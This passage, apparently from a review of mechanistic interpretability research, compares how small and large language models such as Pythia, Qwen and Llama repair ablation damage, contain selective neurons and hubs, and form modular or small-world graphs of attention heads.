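*H* is the final loss in the logit difference, and *D* is the support removed. *R* is the gain when copy-suppression heads suppress the right answer less. *B* is the change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLP blocks, and *N* is the effect of the final scaling.

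The table also shows the results when the team froze the backup heads' outputs at their normal values so that these heads could not respond. The team defined the backup heads as the smallest group that supplied 90 per cent of the positive response from other heads.

| Model | Support removed (logits) | Final loss | Share of damage that reached the output | Backup heads | Extra loss with backups frozen |
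|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% | 9 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% | 14 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% | 19 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% | 32 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 34 | 0.30 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and favoured the right name slightly more than before. In the three larger ones, more than half of the damage reached the output. So larger models had more backup heads but less effective repair. The backups still helped at every size, since freezing them always made the loss worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that partly cancel, but they haven't tested this.

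The results look more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a gradual decline. The number of heads also jumps there, from 384 to 1,024, so the drop could be due to the models' layout as much as their parameter count. Pythia-12B has 34 backup heads and Pythia-410M has 9, but they make up no larger a share of all heads in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M.

Repair didn't work the same way in all the smaller models. In Pythia-410M, most of it came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less. The team thinks that small models tend to favour the right answer too strongly in the middle layers and correct this later, so damage leaves less to correct. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, almost all the repair came from other heads. In Pythia-1B, though, the copy-suppression heads seem to have compensated when the one backup head was frozen. Freezing that head added only 0.10 logits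 to the loss, but freezing the copy-suppression heads as well brought the loss to 0.82, slightly more than the support originally removed.

The team found a similar pattern when they stored the retrieval heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in Pythia-410M to 91 per cent in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another family of open models, it rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Pythia, but the evidence comes from one task with simple prompts. The error estimates cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

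If the pattern is general, it will bias comparisons of circuit size. In a small model that repairs itself well, ACDC may discard connections that the intact model uses, because other components compensate for their removal. In a larger model with weaker repair, ACDC would keep the same connections. Circuits could then appear to grow with model size even if the intact models used the same number of connections. Researchers could check for this by freezing the later components that respond to each ablation and measuring the circuits again.

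## Neurons and modules in small and large language models

A circuit covers one task. Other studies compare whole models, either by how selectively their neurons respond or by the structure of graphs built from their parts. The studies below are all preprints, and they use such different units and cut-offs that their results can't be placed on a single scale.

### Neurons that recur in separate models

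Dravid and colleagues call the neurons they matched between models Rosetta neurons. To find them, they ran two separately trained models of similar size on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated the activations of every MLP neuron in one model with those of every MLP neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each correlates better with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model.

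This rule sets no minimum correlation, so a poor match could count. As a check, the team applied the same procedure to untrained networks and found few matches and no steady trend with size.

The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, so over that fiftyfold range their share of the total would fall to between about a seventh and a third of its original value.

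To measure selectivity, the team compared the direction in which each neuron writes to the residual stream with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron's direction lines up strongly with those of a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. They scored this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme. In Pythia, the average score of the Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell and stayed near zero throughout.

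Image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters showed a similar split. The team gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether they shared a coherent visual feature. In larger models, more of the Rosetta neurons passed this test and fewer of the other neurons did.

The matching rule may cause part of the rise in selectivity. A larger model has more candidates for each closest match, so a smaller share of its neurons qualify. If selective neurons are easier to match, a stricter rule would pick out a more selective group even if the neurons hadn't changed. But it would also leave more of the selective neurons unmatched, which should raise the average selectivity of the unmatched group. In Pythia that average fell, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the most selective 1 per cent of neurons at every size would avoid the problem.

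### From general text to code and maths

Rosetta neurons in larger Pythia models also respond to narrower kinds of text. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and sorted them into code, maths, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. If code made up 10 per cent of the tokens but 25 per cent of the top passages, its score would be 2.5.

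As the models grew, the scores for code and maths rose, and those for general prose and conversation fell. The other neurons' preferences stayed fairly stable across sizes. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the larger ones weren't trained on more code, but they presumably learned it better. The shift could therefore be due to skill as much as size.

A Rosetta neuron can respond very narrowly. The team used the activations of one in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it contained all of the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. These two neurons were hand-picked, so the comparison doesn't show how narrowly a typical Rosetta neuron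 responds.

These results describe what the neurons respond to. They are not yet evidence of functional specialisation, because a neuron that is active only on JavaScript might still have little effect on the model's output.

### Why selective neurons might multiply slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which features of the input compete for neurons. There are more features than neurons, so most features have to share. The features are ranked by importance, and the feature at rank *r* has an importance of *r* to the power of −β. Its isolation, *s_r*, compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from other features. A network with *N* neurons maximises

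*Σ_r r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with Σ_r s_r no more than κN*

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than making a clean one even cleaner. The best solution is

*s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1*

for features ranked above the cut-off *r₀*, and zero for all the others. The cut-off grows in proportion to *N* to the power of 1/β.

If β is 2, a model with four times as many neurons has a cut-off twice as far down the ranking. It isolates about twice as many features, so the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Features that were already isolated become much cleaner, with *s_r* rising from 3 to 15 for a feature halfway to the old cut-off. Features beyond the new cut-off remain mixed together. Rarer patterns, such as those in code, would fall within the cut-off only in larger models, which fits the shift in the kinds of text.

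The team measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7, which correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. But the mathematical model assumes that β is above 1, which guarantees that isolated features grow more slowly than neurons. The model therefore shows that the findings are consistent with one another, but it doesn't predict the exponent. Dravid and colleagues also say that someone still has to derive these effects from how training works.

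### Neurons for languages and code

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested selective neurons by ablating them in three instruction-tuned models. They measured each MLP neuron's average activity on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, then divided its activity in each domain by the total for all four to get that domain's share. A neuron equally active in every domain has a share of 0.25 in each. They called a neuron strongly selective if its largest share was above 0.60.

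For each domain, they then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share, measured the rise in the model's loss, and subtracted the rise caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The loss is in nats, and each extra nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

| Model | MLP neurons | Strongly selective | Average damage to the neurons' own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
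| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250,880 | 1.14% | 1.82 nats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 | 0.65% | 2.19 nats |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.84% | 3.37 nats |

The average effect on the other three domains was at most 0.06 nats in any model, which indicates clear functional specialisation. The damage rises with model size, but the share of selective neurons shows no steady trend. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their selective neurons without having proportionally more of them.

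Three models from three developers are weak evidence of a trend, since three numbers in random order will be ascending one time in six. The models also trained on different text and split it into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't quite comparable.

Most of Mistral's high average comes from Chinese, where the damage was 8.58 nats. The damage in its other three domains averages about 1.6 nats, below the overall averages of both smaller models. When the team zeroed only 0.5 per cent of the neurons, the damage to Chinese was 6.09 nats in Mistral and 0.57 in Qwen. Qwen's developer, a Chinese company, presumably trained it on far more Chinese text, so Qwen may spread its knowledge of the language over many more neurons. The training data could explain this gap as easily as model size.

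The two measures also describe different sets of neurons. The four sets that the team zeroed hardly overlap and together contain about 8 per cent of each model's neurons, but only about 1 per cent have a share above 0.60. Most of the zeroed neurons therefore fall below the cut-off for strong selectivity. Whether a neuron reaches that cut-off also depends on the list of domains. If the team had added Portuguese, many neurons for Spanish would probably have been active on both languages and dropped below 0.60.

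Zeroing the code neurons also hurt the models' answers to maths word problems in English. Compared with zeroing random neurons, it lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points in Qwen, 24.0 in Llama and 16.0 in Mistral, with no trend with model size. A set of neurons chosen for one domain can therefore serve another. The scores are noisy, since zeroing random neurons raised Qwen's accuracy by about 5 points.

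The team repeated the analysis with questions from academic subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and elementary science), but this time none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60. A simple classifier could still use the models' activations to identify the subject more than 85 per cent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues argue that training separates neurons only when the texts use mostly different tokens, as Chinese and code do. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary.

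Activity alone may not support so strong a conclusion. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, but they selected the neurons by their effect on the answer.

### Graphs of attention heads in Qwen3

A model could have more selective neurons without dividing into clearer groups. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* studies groups of attention heads in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It measures the size of each head's output at every token while the models answer ten maths word problems, and builds two graphs from these measurements.

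In the preservation graph, two heads have a strong edge if both carry the same information and still carry it one token later. In the composition graph, they have a strong edge if the pair carries information that neither head provides alone, and this is still true one token later. The study scores each graph by modularity Q and by global efficiency:

*E = Σ_ij (1 / d_ij) / N(N − 1)*

*N* is the number of heads, and *d_ij* is the length of the shortest path between heads *i* and *j*, with stronger edges counting as shorter. The sum does not pair a head with itself. If three heads form a chain with edges of length 1, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, and the efficiency is 0.83. Joining the two ends with another edge of length 1 would raise it to 1.

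The composition graphs tended to be more efficient and the preservation graphs more modular. The study presents these scores only as curves and warns that they depend on how the graphs were built.

Raw scores from different models are hard to compare because Q varies with the numbers of nodes and connections, and efficiency rises if every edge gets stronger. The fairest comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which both have 36 layers of 32 heads. Qwen3-14B, whose graphs were the most spread out, has 40 layers of 40 heads. The study links Qwen3-4B's compact graph partly to its smaller depth, but depth can't explain any difference from Qwen3-8B.

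### Hub neurons

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for hubs, which are neurons with strong connections to many others. They use "neuron" to mean one dimension of the residual stream at a given layer, not an MLP neuron. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 of these per layer and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. They measure the connection between two neurons by the correlation between their values as the model reads a text.

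Of the 50 hubs that were strongest on average in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly 40 were hubs in every text tested. The team then set the top 1 per cent of hubs in a middle layer to zero in five models and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. The last column below is calculated rather than measured, and gives the starting accuracy from which each loss would bring the model to exactly 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

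| Model | Loss of accuracy | Starting accuracy if the model fell to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

Zeroing a random 1 per cent reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, so the hubs clearly matter. The greater losses in larger models may not mean that those models rely on the hubs more, because a more accurate model can lose more before it is reduced to guessing. The starting accuracies in the last column, which treat the losses as shares of the original accuracy (the most natural reading), are plausible for models of these sizes. All five models could therefore have fallen to chance, in which case the losses would rise with size only because the larger models were more accurate before the ablation. Measuring the share of above-chance accuracy lost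 would remove this effect.

A weaker ablation would also help, because all five models dropped to chance accuracy and so can't be ranked by how much they depend on their hubs. The team zeroed a fixed share, which was about 9 numbers in the smallest model and 51 in the largest.

Strong hubs don't rule out specialisation. Zheng and colleagues built an average graph for each of ten academic subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Every pair of graphs had a correlation above 0.9, as expected if all the subjects use the same hubs. The graphs for maths, physics and engineering correlated more strongly with one another (above 0.98) than with the graph for law (below 0.95). Intervening on one number in the stream changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and technology questions as to social science questions. The team tested many numbers to find this one, so an extreme case was likely to turn up.

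Before looking for selective neurons, Armstrong and colleagues set aside the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest average activity, because removing those neurons damages performance in every domain. Their results therefore can't show whether larger models also depend more on shared neurons.

### Small-world networks

A small-world network has tight local groups but short paths between any two nodes. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, tested whether attention heads form such networks. They recorded each head's queries while a model answered reasoning questions, and measured how closely each pair of heads' queries varied together across questions. They kept the same share of the strongest pairs in every model, ignoring the exact strengths.

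Their small-world index is

*SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)*

*E* is global efficiency again, with every edge counting as one step. *C* is the clustering coefficient, averaged over all the heads. A head's coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. For example, a head with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs are linked, its coefficient is 0.5.

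*C_rand* and *E_rand* come from randomised graphs, which the team made by swapping the ends of edges while keeping each head's number of neighbours the same. This preserves the hubs, so hubs alone can't produce a high index. Good clustering can make up for poor efficiency. If *C* is 0.6 against 0.3 for the random graphs, and *E* is 0.45 against 0.5, the index is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

The team studied three Qwen3 models and three Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models that predicted the answers to reasoning questions better had a higher index. But larger models usually predict answers better, and six models from two families are too few to tell whether the higher index is related to size or to better prediction.

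The index also rose during the training of Pythia-6.9B, along with the model's reasoning performance. The model's size was constant, so the index can rise without the model growing. This correlation doesn't show that small-world structure improves reasoning, because any property that changes steadily during training would also correlate with performance.

The randomised graphs preserve each head's number of neighbours but not its layer. Heads in neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream, so their queries may vary together even if the heads have different functions. Such correlations would link heads at similar depths and raise the clustering coefficient. As with the communities in GPT-2, a fair test needs random graphs that also preserve the distance in layers between linked heads.

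Huang and colleagues also measured the index after removing half of each model's weights. They compared a standard pruning method, SparseGPT, with a version that used the graph to decide where to remove fewer weights:

| Model | Index after standard pruning | Index after graph-guided pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.51 | 0.67 |
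| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The index rises with size in Qwen3, including between the two models with the same layout. In Llama, nearly all of the rise is between 1 and 3 billion parameters. However, these models have lost half their weights, and the index may rise only because larger models withstand that loss better. The reported standard deviations reach 0.76, more than the gap between any two models in the same column, so the ranking is very uncertain unless the deviations are in a different unit.

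The team used the Louvain algorithm to divide the attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B into communities and estimated each head's importance from gradients. Among the most important quarter of heads, 89 per cent had connections concentrated in relatively few communities, compared with 37 per cent of the rest. The important heads therefore look more like members of particular communities than bridges between them, although this result comes from only one model.

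Pruning provided a stronger test of this idea, with mixed results. The team protected the layers and heads that the graph marked as important, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they removed 70 per cent of Qwen3-8B's weights without this protection, using a method called Wanda, its perplexity was 71.1. Protecting both layers and heads reduced it to 52.6, protecting only layers reduced it to 58.3, and protecting only heads raised it to 97.6. The graph helps identify which layers to protect, but the evidence for the roles of individual heads is much weaker.

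### Susceptibility clusters

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's inputs instead of its parts. Each input is a token in its context, such as a full stop at the end of a sentence. They made many small random changes to the trained weights and recorded how the model's loss on that token varied, relative to its average loss. An attention head's susceptibility to the input is the negative of the covariance between this relative loss and a quantity tied to the head. Each input gets one number per head.

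They did this for 780,000 inputs in Pythia-14M, linked each input to those with the most similar numbers, and searched for groups with low conductance. Conductance is the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, and n-cut is the sum of this ratio over all groups. They found 510 clusters, including ones for words that start sentences, variable names in maths, and the tokens "True" and "False". About half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M.

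The theory behind the method is that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons. The team tested the same groups of inputs in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the groups were still coherent. Larger models therefore seem to keep many of the distinctions the smallest one makes.

Two of these 510 clusters can involve all the same heads in different proportions, so they can't be counted as 510 modules. The number of clusters is also a poor way to compare how specialised models of different sizes are. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384, so the algorithm searches for groups in a very different space. Susceptibilities are estimated by random sampling, and Urdshals and colleagues had to use very different settings for similar sampling in small and large Pythia models. If the method found fewer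 clusters in a larger model, poor measurement would be a more likely cause than a loss of structure.

### Specialised parts, shared hubs or both

The Rosetta neurons provide the best evidence that larger models contain more specialised parts. The trend holds within Pythia, where models of every size are trained on the same text, and similar trends appear in other families. But Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the model as size increases. Circuits in larger Pythia models also have more edges, but a smaller share of all possible edges.

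The evidence that larger models rely more heavily on shared hubs is weaker. Zheng and colleagues show that hubs matter at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the larger models' scores may fall further only because they start higher.

Both could be true, since a larger model might add neurons for JavaScript and Chinese while every task still depends on the same few numbers in the residual stream. We can't tell from the small-world index whether this happens, because its random graphs keep the hubs and so cancel out much of their effect.

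Ablating both specialised neurons and hubs in the same models would be more informative. If specialised neurons become more important as models grow, removing a domain's own neurons should do more damage to that domain in larger models, without doing more damage to others. If hubs become more important, removing a few of them should reduce every domain's above-chance performance by a larger fraction in larger models. Researchers could also use Pythia's saved checkpoints to compare a fully trained small model with an earlier checkpoint of a larger one that has the same loss. Any difference between them would be harder to attribute to skill, although the larger model would have seen less text.
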